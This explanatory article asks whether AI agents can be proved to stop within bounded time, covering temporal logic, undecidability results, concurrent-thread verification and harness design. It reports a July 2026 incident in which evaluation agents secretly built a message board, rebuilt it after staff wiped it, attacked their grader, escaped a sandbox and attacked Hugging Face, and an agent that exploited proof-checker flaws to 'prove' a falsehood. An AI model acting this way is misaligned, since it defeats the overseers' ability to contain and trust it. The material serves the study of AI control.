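# Whether AI systems can be guaranteed to halt or be corrected within bounded time

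## What a bounded-time stop guarantee says

A bounded-time stop guarantee for an AI system is a proof that, whenever someone orders the system to stop, it will reach a safe state within a fixed time and stay there, in every possible run. A safe state is a condition of the system and its surroundings in which the system can remain without causing harm. Such a guarantee matters in practice because many AI systems now run commands, send messages and move money, often several of these at once. Whether anyone can prove it is partly a question in the theory of computation and partly one of engineering, and the answer depends a good deal on what "stop" means.

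Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent's language model only writes text, so a separate program sends it requests, reads its replies and carries out the actions specified in them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls this program the harness. The shop's harness has eight workers calling tools in parallel, some to query a database, some to send emails and some to issue refunds. The vendor promises in its manual that the agent "will stop within five seconds" after an operator presses Stop.

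A guarantee that an AI system will stop within five seconds could mean that the screen shows "stopped" by then, that no new tool call begins after that, or that no refund reaches a customer's account after that. In practice, one of these can be true while another is false. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in a home-built harness. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work, and the process ended about 30 seconds later with the exit code for success. This happened in all three trials.

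Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, counts an action as done at its commit point, the moment after which the tool that started it can no longer withdraw it. An email commits when it is handed over for delivery, and a payment commits at the request that captures the money. Stop latency is then the time from the stop order to the system's last effect on the world, regardless of what the screen shows in the meantime.

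### Threads, interleavings and locks

The eight workers are threads, which are sequences of instructions that a program runs at the same time and that share memory. There are usually more threads than processor cores, so a part of the operating system called the scheduler keeps pausing one thread and resuming another. The resulting order of the threads' steps is called an interleaving. The programmer does not choose it, and it can differ between two runs of the same program on the same input.

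Suppose each worker checks a shared "stop" flag before it calls a tool. Worker 5 finds the flag clear, but the scheduler pauses it before it calls the tool. The operator then presses Stop, which sets the flag. When the scheduler resumes worker 5, the worker has already done its check, so it sends the refund.

Joshi warns that a harness that checks once per step can let a tool start after a stop request, and suggests a stricter option of checking before every tool start and every new request to the model. More frequent checks shorten the gap between check and action, but closing it completely requires making the two a single indivisible step, which programmers do with locks. Only one thread can hold a lock at a time, and any other thread that needs it must wait. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime (the software layer on which a group of agents runs) that re-checks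 each registered outside action while holding the same lock that an incoming containment command needs. The command therefore takes effect either before the check, in which case it blocks the action, or after the runtime has committed to the action. But if a thread stalls while holding a lock, every thread waiting for that lock stalls too, possibly including the one meant to carry out the stop.

### Four claims in one sentence

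"It will stop within five seconds" can stand for claims of very different strength, which it helps to name:

- "It can stop": after a stop order, at least one run reaches a safe state. Whether some run of a program can arrive at a given state is the question of reachability.
- "It eventually stops": after a stop order, every run reaches a safe state, with no limit on how long that takes.
- "It stops within T": after a stop order, every run reaches a safe state in at most T time units.
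- "It stays stopped": once a run has reached a safe state after a stop order, it does not leave it, at least until an authorised person starts the system again.

A sales demonstration in which the agent halts on command shows only that it can stop. The difference between "it eventually stops" and "it stops within T" is easier to miss. A worker might have to log out of a remote server before it quits, and keep trying until the server answers. If the server always answers eventually but can take arbitrarily long, every run stops, but no deadline T holds for all runs.

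In the notation of temporal logic, which is a logic for statements about how things change over time, "it stops within T" reads

$$\Box\,(\text{stop} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le T}\ \text{safe})$$

The box means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond with its subscript means "at some moment within the next T time units". The whole formula means it is always true that if someone orders a stop, the system is in a safe state at some moment within the next T time units. People who write specifications use this form for many things besides stopping. *Bounded Response*, which describes the form as a reusable pattern, gives the example of a machine that must inform its user within 11 time units whenever it starts to assume a malfunction.

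The word "always" is important because it covers stop orders that arrive at awkward moments as well as those that arrive while the agent is idle. Joshi therefore recommends a test that holds a turn of the agent's work open and sends the stop order in six different phases, including in the middle of a tool call, during the wait before a retry, and while a request for a person's approval is still open on the screen.

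To add "it stays stopped", one more box goes in:

$$\Box\,(\text{stop} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le T}\,\Box\ \text{safe})$$

A stronger guarantee requires the system to enter a safe state within T and stay there. Allowing it to restart would need a further clause. An incident in July 2026 shows why staying in the safe state has to be a separate requirement. According to Zhan and colleagues, agents that were supposed to work in isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI had turned a shared package repository into a message board. Staff halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. Some 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The halt may well have worked if "the system" means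 only the agents running at that moment, but it did not last if the term covers everything the evaluations could start up again. A guarantee needs to specify which meaning it uses.

### What a deadline changes

Leslie Lamport introduced a division of such claims in 1977 that the field still uses. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, a liveness property that some good thing eventually does. ("Safety" here is a technical term for a kind of claim and has no special tie to a "safe state".)

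*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave liveness its exact definition. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program ends. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For a liveness property, every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property. The requirement that two threads never execute the same protected section of code at once is a safety property, while termination is a liveness property. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

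"It eventually stops" is a pure liveness property, so no finite record can refute it. If the refund agent is still issuing refunds an hour or even a week after the stop order, the claim could still be true, because the agent might stop in the next minute. "It stops within five seconds" can be refuted by a single log entry that shows the agent still acting at 5.1 seconds, with no safe state before it, and nothing that happens later can undo that. Adding a deadline therefore turns a liveness property into a safety property, provided that the clock reading counts as part of the state. Once "it stays stopped" is included as well, the whole guarantee forbids one event, an unsafe moment later than the deadline T after a stop order.

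Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, writes that a response within a fixed time has "many characteristics of safety", and attributes this to the assumption that time keeps advancing. A mathematical model can violate that assumption. If the model allows infinitely many steps within the first four seconds, it may never reach the fifth second, so a five-second deadline never passes.

A deadline turns the guarantee from a liveness property into a safety property, which also changes how to prove it. According to Alpern and Schneider, a safety proof uses an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of tasks left to close. With a deadline, the proof no longer needs the liveness argument, but it needs a time limit for every step, and finding those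 limits is often harder than making the liveness argument.

Some stop contracts set no time limit. Khan's cancellation contract requires that no further effect of the run occur once the caller observes the stop. Khan deliberately includes only safety clauses, which don't require that anything eventually happen, so a cancel command that never reported back would satisfy the contract. That is reasonable for someone worried about false reassurance, but it doesn't help an operator who needs the refunds to end by a certain time.

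### What a check can establish

A question about programs is decidable if a single procedure gives the correct yes-or-no answer for every program. For example, whether a program's text contains the word "refund" is decidable. A question is undecidable if no such procedure exists. The standard example is whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. Undecidability rules out only a procedure that works for every program, so it may still be obvious whether a particular program halts.

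Practical checks have different limits. A conservative analysis never wrongly reports that a program has the property, but it fails to prove some programs that do. For instance, a checker that accepts only programs without loops or recursion would reject a harmless loop that counts to ten. An under-approximation, such as pressing Stop a hundred times and timing the result, examines only some runs, so it can find violations but cannot rule them out.

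Joshi's catalogue of design rules for harnesses contains both kinds of approximation. One rule lets a shell command run without a person's approval only if a strict reading of the command matches, character for character, what the shell will do. The rule is conservative, so it sends all other commands to a person, including odd but harmless ones. Joshi's own harness does not yet meet this rule. The label "Tested" marks an under-approximation. For a rule about every case, it means that no counterexample turned up in the cases tried. The rule that no tool starts after the harness accepts a stop has this label, yet Joshi reports that one stop test failed once in ten runs, with no cause found. The fault may lie in the test rather than the harness, since Joshi knows of a test that counted arrivals in the same millisecond as late, but if the late event was real, the one failure matters more than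 the nine passes.

All of this is prediction, in which someone examines a program and concludes that it will stop. Enforcement means making a program comply while it runs, as when the operating system kills a process without needing its cooperation. Enforcement doesn't require predicting what the program will do, but it does require showing that the mechanism will work in time. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method for testing agents in which a shutdown request appears in the agent's input in the middle of a task. The agent can verify the request's signature, and then either halts or continues. This is not enforcement, because the request takes effect only if the agent complies, so a guarantee based on it would still depend on a prediction of the agent's behaviour.

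### Where the seconds go

Four delays separate the start of a problem from its last effect: someone or something has to notice the problem, a person or program has to decide to order a stop, the order has to reach every running part, and each part has to finish or abandon what it is doing. Only the last two count toward the stop latency, because the guaranteed time starts when the order is given.

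The first two can be long. Zhan and colleagues ran a smart-home service with a corrupted device schedule and delayed the alert until 15 seconds after the assistant began serving requests. By then, seven faulty lamp commands had already gone through in the median run. Khan allows seconds to minutes for human operators to decide.

Delivering a command can take much longer than pilot tests suggest. In pilot runs at three sites, Zhan and colleagues found that 99 in 100 control commands were confirmed within 187 to 329 milliseconds, depending on the site, and they used 400 milliseconds for planning. In the main runs, the time needed to confirm 99 in 100 commands reached 2,299 milliseconds at the busiest site, more than five times the planning figure. A guarantee of delivery within 400 milliseconds would therefore have been wrong. The researchers deliberately avoided relying on that figure in their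 safety claim, which starts only when the confirmations arrive.

Joshi's command, which ran on for about 30 seconds, is an example of the time it can take to finish or abandon work. If every stage has a time limit, those limits add up to a limit for the whole system. For example, if every order arrives within half a second, and every worker is safe within two and a half seconds of receiving it, the system is safe within three seconds. But if even one worker can wait indefinitely for a remote server, the whole system has no time limit.

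Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls a second and has a stop latency of 3 seconds. If it keeps up that rate until it stops, it makes 120 more calls after the stop order. If noticing the problem takes 20 seconds and deciding to stop the agent takes another 60, the agent makes 3,200 calls before the order, and even a perfect guarantee on stop latency would prevent none of them. Halving the decision time would prevent 1,200 calls, compared with 20 for eliminating a half-second delivery delay within the stop latency.

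There are three main views on whether anyone can give a bounded-time stop guarantee for AI systems. One is that no general guarantee exists, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it will reach a safe state. Another is that engineers can build systems that provably stop. The third is that a mechanism outside the program can enforce the stop, whatever the program does.

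## The view that no general guarantee is possible

The case against a general guarantee starts from the fact that it is impossible to write a checker that reads any agent's code and always answers correctly whether that agent will reach a safe state after a stop order. The vendor of the refund agent could not build one, however good its programmers are. This result goes back to a proof that Alan Turing published in 1936.

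### From halting to harm

Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that Turing's own proof was about whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. The more familiar, equivalent version is about whether a program ever halts. Suppose a procedure D could answer that question for every program and every input. A programmer could then write a program G that takes a program's text as input and uses D to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. G then loops forever if D answers "halts" and halts if D answers "runs forever". When G runs on its own text, D is wrong whichever answer it gives, so D cannot exist.

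Halting is still confirmable, meaning that some procedure eventually answers "yes" for every program that halts and never does so for one that doesn't. The procedure is to run the program and answer "yes" if it halts. Running forever is not confirmable, because if it were, one could run the two confirming procedures side by side until one of them answered, which would decide whether the program halts.

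Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or of what the program does while it runs. Harm often happens while a program runs, so Kang and Kim derive the undecidability of safety directly from the undecidability of the halting problem.

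Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this argument to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They consider a function that decides, for any program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Suppose a program runs some other program P and then does something harmful, such as emptying the shop's bank account. It does harm if and only if P halts, so a function that could decide harm for every program could also decide halting. Stopping an agent raises a similar problem. If an agent responds to a stop order by running P to the end and then closing its connections, it reaches a safe state if and only if P halts. This undecidability arises even with a single thread, and multiple threads add another source of it.

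*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), a preprint of the same work, starts from a best case in which people already have a perfectly reliable set of control strategies, written in a precise programming language, so the difficulty does not come from vague ideas about harm. According to their abstract, Alfonseca and colleagues do assume that a superintelligence will contain a program that includes every program a universal Turing machine can run. (A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program and never runs out of memory.) Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which describes powerful AI systems as uncontainable, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". The Max Planck Society's press release is headlined *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a claim that has not been proved. Its text makes the weaker claim, which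 does have a proof, that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would do harm.

### Prohibitions and duties to respond

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out which promises about programs can be settled by evidence. In the paper's setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time, but the search for a certificate has no time limit.

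Violations of a prohibition ("never do X") are confirmable. The certificate is the number of the step at which the program does X, and the gatekeeper checks it by running the program that far. Compliance is not confirmable, because the program that runs P and then does X is safe exactly if P never halts. Pérez-Acle gives an example that needs no artificial P. A short program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does X if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is true. The program passed his bounded tests at every length he tried, up to a million steps.

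A duty to respond ("every request eventually gets an answer") is worse, because neither violations nor compliance are confirmable. To confirm a violation, the gatekeeper would have to show that some request never gets an answer, and no finite record shows an endless wait. To confirm compliance, it would have to cover every request that might ever arrive. Pérez-Acle proves each half with a small program:

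- One program, on request number n, runs P for n steps. It answers if P has not halted by then, and otherwise loops forever. It answers every request exactly if P never halts, so confirming compliance would mean confirming that P runs forever.
- Another program ignores the request number, runs P, and answers once P has halted. It violates the duty exactly if P never halts, so confirming the violation would mean the same thing.

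The difference between the two kinds of promise also shows when they are written out:

$$\text{prohibition: } \forall t\ \neg X(t) \qquad\qquad \text{duty to respond: } \forall n\ \exists t\ \text{Answered}(n,t)$$

The prohibition requires that for all times t, the program has not done X. The duty requires that for all requests n, there is a time t by which the program has answered. The "there is" inside the "for all" means that the duty amounts to infinitely many open-ended searches instead of one, and Pérez-Acle proves that no reformulation removes this difference. An imaginary device that correctly answered every question about halting would settle all prohibitions of this kind but not all duties to respond.

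"It eventually stops" is a requirement to respond to requests. Each situation in which a stop order might arrive counts as a request, and the agent must eventually respond by reaching a safe state. So in general, nobody can confirm either that an agent will meet this requirement or that it won't.

A deadline turns the promise to stop into a prohibition on stopping late, so violations can be confirmed. Compliance still cannot be confirmed in general, because the deadline limits how long the agent may take to stop, not how long it may run before the order comes. Suppose an agent runs P in the background and obeys stop orders within five seconds, but ignores them once P has halted. It keeps the five-second promise if and only if P never halts. A bounded-time guarantee is therefore easier to handle than an open-ended promise to stop, but no easier to certify than "never do X".

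### What a time budget buys

The picture changes if the whole run has a limit. Many systems already cut programs off after a set time, so suppose that only the first T steps count. Every requirement that Pérez-Acle considers then becomes decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and look. (For a duty to respond, the number of requests needs a limit as well.)

On some programs, a checker cannot do better by reading the code. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program does X if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden", so any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take a number of steps on this program that grows in proportion to T. The program stays short because it needs only the checker's code and the number T.

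Pérez-Acle also built and ran these programs, testing eight checkers, each against the program written to defeat it, at eight budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the whole budget was right every time. The other seven were wrong at every budget, including those that simulated the program for half the budget, searched the code for the forbidden instruction, or flipped a coin.

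In the worst case, then, checking a program in advance takes about as long as running it in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) and blocking X if it occurs. A check that is faster on every program must misjudge some of them or return no answer.

### How often the obstruction arises

All these results concern the worst case and leave open whether ordinary programs ever come near it. Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Of those whose behaviour he could settle, 1.6% did the forbidden thing at some point. He applied a crude test that runs a program for a fixed number of steps and passes it if nothing forbidden has happened. Among unsafe 24-instruction programs, the test missed 30.2% with 8 steps, 2.9% with 16 and 0.2% with 32. In the entire sample, it missed two programs with 64 steps and none with 128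 or more.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". That seems right for prohibitions in this sample, but it only partly carries over to a stop guarantee. He did not measure the duty to respond. He did include a rule against leaking a secret, which requires a program's published output to be the same whatever the secret is, and longer tests did not remove the errors for this rule. From 64 steps onwards, the test kept rejecting up to 0.37% of the compliant programs, because these publish the same endless sequence at different speeds in the two runs that the test compares. Random strings of instructions also poorly represent code that an AI agent writes, and Pérez-Acle says they poorly represent deployed agents in general.

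An agent might also work against the check. According to Kang and Kim, the agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 first attacked the program that graded them, then chained several previously unknown vulnerabilities to get out of a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated. This is some reason not to rely on how random programs behave. But the agents exploited ordinary flaws in one system and did not need a program that contradicts its own checker, so the incident is not an example of undecidability.

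### The claim that safe general AI is impossible

A stronger version of the view goes beyond checkers and holds that an AI that is both general and verifiably safe is structurally impossible, so better engineering will never produce one. The argument combines several theorems that require quite different assumptions.

The argument for this view begins with a fixed AI system that must handle unlimited inputs. Rice's theorem then rules out a general procedure for verifying its behaviour. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any fixed, consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some true statements without a proof. This part of the argument applies only if inputs are unbounded and the system is treated as an arbitrary program. Gödel's theorem also gives no reason to think that "this refund agent stops" is one of the unprovable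 statements.

The argument is meant to hold even for finite machines, and for this it relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. No procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure, so none can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. There are infinitely many of these configurations, since they can be of any finite size. But a vendor who ships an agent for one known configuration doesn't need a certificate for all the others, and an exhaustive search would settle whether the agent is safe on that one.

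The remaining obstacle in that case is how long the check takes. For some specifications, the check belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists. This is the only part of the argument that needs neither unbounded machines nor an open-ended class of programs. It shows that some requirements take too long to check, but not whether a particular stop requirement is one of them.

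For systems that modify themselves, no procedure can decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, applied here to the property of staying safe through a change, and it allows the system to rewrite itself in any way a computer could carry out. A system whose changes are restricted can still have a lasting certificate, so the result does not support the proposed conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing can have one. For example, if the refund agent may rewrite its prompts and tools but cannot change the code that handles stop orders, a proof that depends only on that code remains valid after every change.

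A related claim is that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, and that this supervisor would need its own supervisor. This holds if a supervisor has to predict everything the system might do, but a device that only has to cut the system's connection to the bank can be far simpler.

The last part of the argument is that for any finite set of tests, someone can build a system that passes all of them and misbehaves on all other inputs. This is a good argument against a certificate based on test results alone. Extending it to every kind of verification requires assuming that a verifier can only observe how the system behaves on finitely many inputs. But a verifier can also read the code, and a finite proof about the code can cover infinitely many inputs.

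### A proof about one program

Kang and Kim's central reply to this view is that Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe ones, but not a proof that one particular program is safe. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge had already given Alfonseca and colleagues this answer in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

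Such a proof usually relies on an invariant. Suppose the agent's harness sends a refund only if a switch is on, and it checks the switch and sends the refund in one indivisible step. A stop order turns the switch off, and no instruction in the harness turns it back on. The invariant is that the switch is off whenever someone has ordered a stop. It holds at the start, because nobody has ordered one yet. Every step preserves it, and it rules out any new refund after the order. Each of these facts concerns the code or a single step, so a person or a program can check them without running the agent. Together they cover runs of any length, whatever text the language model produces.

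CSER also argued that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. This part of the reply is less convincing now, since many agents routinely write and run programs, and Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has to handle such programs. But the proof about the switch depends on whether those programs can send a refund without going through the harness, not on what they compute.

The reply has limits, most of which Kang and Kim set out. The search for a proof may fail, and there is no rule for when to stop looking. Some safe programs cannot be proved safe from a given set of axioms. Kang and Kim therefore recommend building a system so that its safety is proved before deployment, instead of looking for a proof after it is built.

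Even a finished proof supports the safety of the deployed system only if the proof-checking software accepts only valid proofs, the axioms are consistent, the formal definition of safety captures what people mean by it, and the mathematical model matches the real system. Any of these conditions can fail. Lean, a widely used proof checker, recently received fixes for three flaws that could let an invalid proof through, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to "prove" a falsehood in two separate ways. In the July incident, the model did not match the system because the tests treated the sandbox's package registry as a channel for fetching software, but the real registry could also send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim note that a proof about the tested model would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

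### Finite memory

Real computers have finite memory, so they are not Turing machines. A machine with n bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states. If a program runs for more than $2^n$ steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state, and it then repeats itself forever. In principle, one can decide whether it will ever do X by running it until a state recurs. Turing's theorem therefore does not strictly apply to any real machine, as Kang and Kim accept.

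In practice this helps very little. A machine with 300 bits of memory (under 40 bytes) has about $10^{90}$ possible states, more than common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle shows that there is no general shortcut, because a checker that is right about every program with m bits of state must take on the order of $2^m$ steps on some of them. Such a checker also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. For this reason Kang and Kim treat the safety of a real system as if it had infinitely many states.

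These are again worst cases over all programs of a given size. The proof about the switch in the refund agent's harness is as short for a machine with 40 gigabytes of memory as for one with 40 bytes, because it doesn't require checking each state.

For any checker that never wrongly certifies a program, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the checker fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does X if it finds one. Since a trustworthy checker cannot issue that certificate, the search goes on forever and the program never does X. He built such programs for four simple checkers. Each program was fewer than 1,000 characters longer than its checker, and no checker certified the program built for it. But anyone who knows that a checker is trustworthy can use this reasoning to prove that its program is safe. A second checker could include that proof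 and accept the program, though it would then miss a different safe program. A vendor who can choose which program to ship does not need a checker that certifies every safe program.

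## Why concurrent programs are harder, and what conservative analysis can still prove

The impossibility results so far concern programs that can compute anything a computer can. Checking much simpler programs can also be undecidable if they have two threads, even when each thread holds only a few yes-or-no values and would be easy to check on its own.

### Two workers that have to agree

When one procedure calls another, the program records on a call stack where to continue after the call returns. A recursive procedure calls itself, so its stack can grow without limit. The refund agent's workers might process linked orders with a procedure that handles one order and then calls itself for the next. For a single recursive thread with finite data, an algorithm can decide whether the thread ever reaches a given point in its code, however deep the stack gets.

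*Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable* (Ramalingam, 2000) proves that no algorithm can do the same for concurrent threads that wait for each other. A precise analysis would have to match each return to the call it belongs to, and it would also have to respect every constraint that the waiting puts on the order of steps. The combination is impossible "even for the simplest of analysis problems". Kahlon, Ivančić and Gupta (2005), in *Reasoning About Threads Communicating via Locks*, outline why two threads suffice:

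1. The threads synchronise by rendezvous. Each makes a series of announcements, and an announcement goes through only if both threads make the same one at the same moment. Otherwise they wait.
2. The announcements that a thread makes from start to finish form a word. The set of words that a recursive program with finite data can produce is a context-free language.
3. Both threads can finish exactly if their two languages share a word.
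4. No algorithm decides, for every pair of context-free languages, whether they share a word.

The last step is easiest to see from a puzzle Emil Post published in 1946. The player gets a few kinds of tile, each with one string of letters on its top half and another on its bottom half. The player can use each kind any number of times and must lay a row in which the top halves spell the same text as the bottom halves. No algorithm can decide, for every set of tiles, whether such a row exists.

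Two small recursive workers can play this puzzle. The top worker picks a tile and announces the letters on its top half. It then either calls itself to pick another tile or announces the sign #. When that is done, it announces the number of the tile it picked. The bottom worker does the same with the bottom halves. If the tiles have top strings $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and bottom strings $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the two languages are

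$$L_{\text{top}} = \{u_{i_1}\cdots u_{i_k}\,\#\,i_k\cdots i_1\} \qquad L_{\text{bottom}} = \{v_{i_1}\cdots v_{i_k}\,\#\,i_k\cdots i_1\}$$

The tile numbers come out in reverse because the last call returns first. They ensure that the workers picked the same tiles in the same order.

Suppose tile 1 has "a" on top and "ab" below, and tile 2 has "bc" on top and "c" below. If both workers pick tile 1 and then tile 2, each announces a, b, c, #, 2, 1, and both finish. Without tile 2, they would always get stuck after the first "a", because the top worker could only announce another "a" or the #, while the bottom worker would have to announce "b". This is easy to work out by hand for these tiles, but a method that could determine whether the workers can finish for every set of tiles would solve Post's puzzle.

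After a stop order, two refund workers might have to close their shared records in step with each other before they quit. If their closing routines are recursive, whether they can both quit is a question of this same form. Each worker needs only finite data, because there are finitely many letters and tile numbers, but its stack is unlimited. Real stacks are limited, but as with finite memory in general, the limit is far too large for anyone to try every case.

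Kahlon and colleagues show that the theorem also holds for two recursive threads that share only locks, because these threads can imitate rendezvous if they are allowed to release the locks in any order. Ordinary locks seem to connect threads much more weakly than rendezvous does, so the theorem is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one way of synchronising.

### From "can stop" to "will stop"

All of this concerns only "it can stop", the weakest of the four claims in the vendor's sentence. *Context-Bounded Verification of Liveness Properties for Multithreaded Shared-Memory Programs* (Baumann, Majumdar and colleagues, 2020) gives a four-line program that shows what "it eventually stops" adds. A shared flag starts at 1. A thread called foo, which acts as a worker, checks the flag and starts a new copy of itself if the flag is still 1. A thread called bar, which acts as the stop order, sets the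 flag to 0.

This program can run forever if the scheduler always picks foo and never bar. We can rule out such runs by assuming a fair scheduler, which eventually runs every thread that keeps being ready. Then bar eventually runs, and foo makes no more copies after that.

Deciding whether a program stops under every fair scheduler is far harder than deciding reachability. Reachability can at least be confirmed, as halting can, by searching longer and longer runs until one reaches the state. A claim about every fair run concerns infinitely long runs, and David Harel proved in 1986 that no fixed chain of "for all numbers" and "there is a number" can express it. (Pérez-Acle's duty to respond needed a chain of only two.) Baumann and colleagues point out that the problem is this hard even with finite shared memory and finitely many recursive threads.

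A fair scheduler doesn't guarantee a deadline, because foo can copy itself a million times before bar runs. But requiring a deadline makes the question easier. Suppose the program counts steps from the stop order. It misses a deadline of T steps exactly when some run reaches step T without having passed through a safe state, so checking the deadline is a reachability question. The counter needs only T + 1 values, so the data stay finite. A deadline thus reduces the problem from Harel's level of difficulty to Ramalingam's, which is still undecidable for recursive threads.

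### What makes the question decidable again

The simplest solution is to forbid recursion. A program with a fixed number of threads, finite data and no recursion has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search can determine which ones it can reach. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of threads. If each of the refund agent's eight workers can be in any of 1,000 states, the eight together have up to $10^{24}$ combinations, not counting the shared memory.

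A different approach keeps recursion but limits how often the scheduler may switch between threads. *Context-Bounded Model Checking of Concurrent Software* (Qadeer and Rehof, 2005) considers runs with at most k contexts, where a context is an unbroken stretch of steps by one thread. Within a context, the thread may do anything, including building a stack of any depth. The algorithm works because a finite automaton can describe the infinite set of stacks that one thread can produce. It computes that automaton for one thread, hands the shared state to another thread, and repeats this up to k times. The automata can grow with each round, so the method is not guaranteed to terminate without a fixed k.

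The running time is polynomial in the size of the program but exponential in k. Each additional context multiplies the bound on the running time by roughly the number of threads times the number of shared states. With eight worker threads and four shared states, that factor is about 32, so the analysis is practical only for small values of k.

Small values are often enough to find serious mistakes. Qadeer and Rehof describe one from a large transaction manager, which a model checker found after a translation of 10,000 lines of code. A client thread wanted to remove a finished transaction from a list, while a timer thread was removing transactions that had timed out:

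- The client checked that the transaction was still in the list, and then the scheduler paused it.
- The timer took the lock, removed the same transaction and released the lock. It had cleared one of the transaction's two links when the scheduler paused it in turn.
- The client resumed, took the lock and saw that the second link was still there.
- The timer resumed and cleared the second link.
- The client followed the link, which now led nowhere, and failed.

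The error needs four switches between threads. An earlier tool, KISS, could not have found it because KISS could explore only two switches in a program with two threads. The error resembles the case where the refund worker checks the stop flag just before the operator sets it, but two extra switches make this error much harder to hit by chance.

Agents that start sub-agents need a further adjustment. Limiting a whole run to ten contexts lets at most ten threads act, which would leave out most runs of an agent that starts fifty sub-agents. *Context-Bounded Analysis for Concurrent Programs with Dynamic Creation of Threads* (Atig, Bouajjani and Qadeer, 2011) therefore limits the number of switches for each thread and lets the number of threads grow freely. Reachability stays decidable, even with recursion, but the computation required rises steeply.

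Many programs cap the number of threads instead. A thread pool has a fixed number of workers that take tasks from a queue, and a task may add more tasks to the queue. Without a limit on switches, two workers running recursive tasks are again enough to make the problem undecidable. Baumann, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) found in *Context-Bounded Verification of Thread Pools* that, with a limit for each task, using a pool makes the problem two exponentials easier than allowing unrestricted thread creation. Its complexity class is then no higher than for a single worker that finishes each task before starting the next. They describe this result as surprising.

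Kahlon and colleagues showed that reachability is efficiently decidable for threads that share only locks and use them in a nested fashion, always releasing the lock they took last. Reachability here means whether two threads can be at two given points at the same time. The analysis can examine each thread separately if it records which locks the thread holds and which others it has taken since taking each one. The two threads can be at their points together unless they hold a lock in common or their histories of taking locks conflict.

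For example, there is a conflict if worker 1 holds the ledger lock and has used the mail lock since taking it, while worker 2 holds the mail lock and has used the ledger lock since taking it. Worker 1 must have finished with the mail lock before worker 2 took the mail lock it now holds, so worker 1 already held the ledger lock by then. Worker 2 could not have used the ledger lock after that, because worker 1 still held it. Kahlon and colleagues used this method to find several bugs in Daisy, a file system that researchers use as a test case.

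*Reachability under Contextual Locking* (Bonnet, Chadha and colleagues, 2013) proves a similar result for programs in which each procedure call, before returning, releases every lock it took, in any order. The result fails for reentrant locks, which a thread may take several times and must release as many times. Such a lock works as a counter, and a program with two counters can compute anything a computer can, so the problem becomes undecidable even without recursion. Java supports reentrant locks, so a small change in the kind of lock can move a harness from a class of programs that is easy to analyze to one for which the problem is undecidable.

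These problems differ greatly in difficulty. For an NP-complete problem, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. An EXPSPACE-complete problem can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the program, and for a 2EXPSPACE-complete problem the exponent itself can grow exponentially.

| Restriction | Cost of deciding reachability | Closest agent design | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
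| Fixed number of threads, no recursion | Search through a number of states that grows exponentially with the number of threads | A fixed set of workers without nested sub-tasks | Atig and colleagues |
| At most k contexts in the whole run | NP-complete | None, because the limit applies to the search and not to the agent | Atig and colleagues |
| Limited switches per thread, free creation of threads | EXPSPACE-complete without recursion, 2EXPSPACE-complete with it | Sub-agents that start further sub-agents | Atig and colleagues; Baumann and colleagues (2020) |
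| Limited switches per task, fixed pool of workers | EXPSPACE-complete | Sub-agents that share a capped number of slots | Baumann and colleagues (2021) |
| Threads that share only locks and release them in the call that took them | Polynomial time | Workers that never read each other's data | Bonnet and colleagues |

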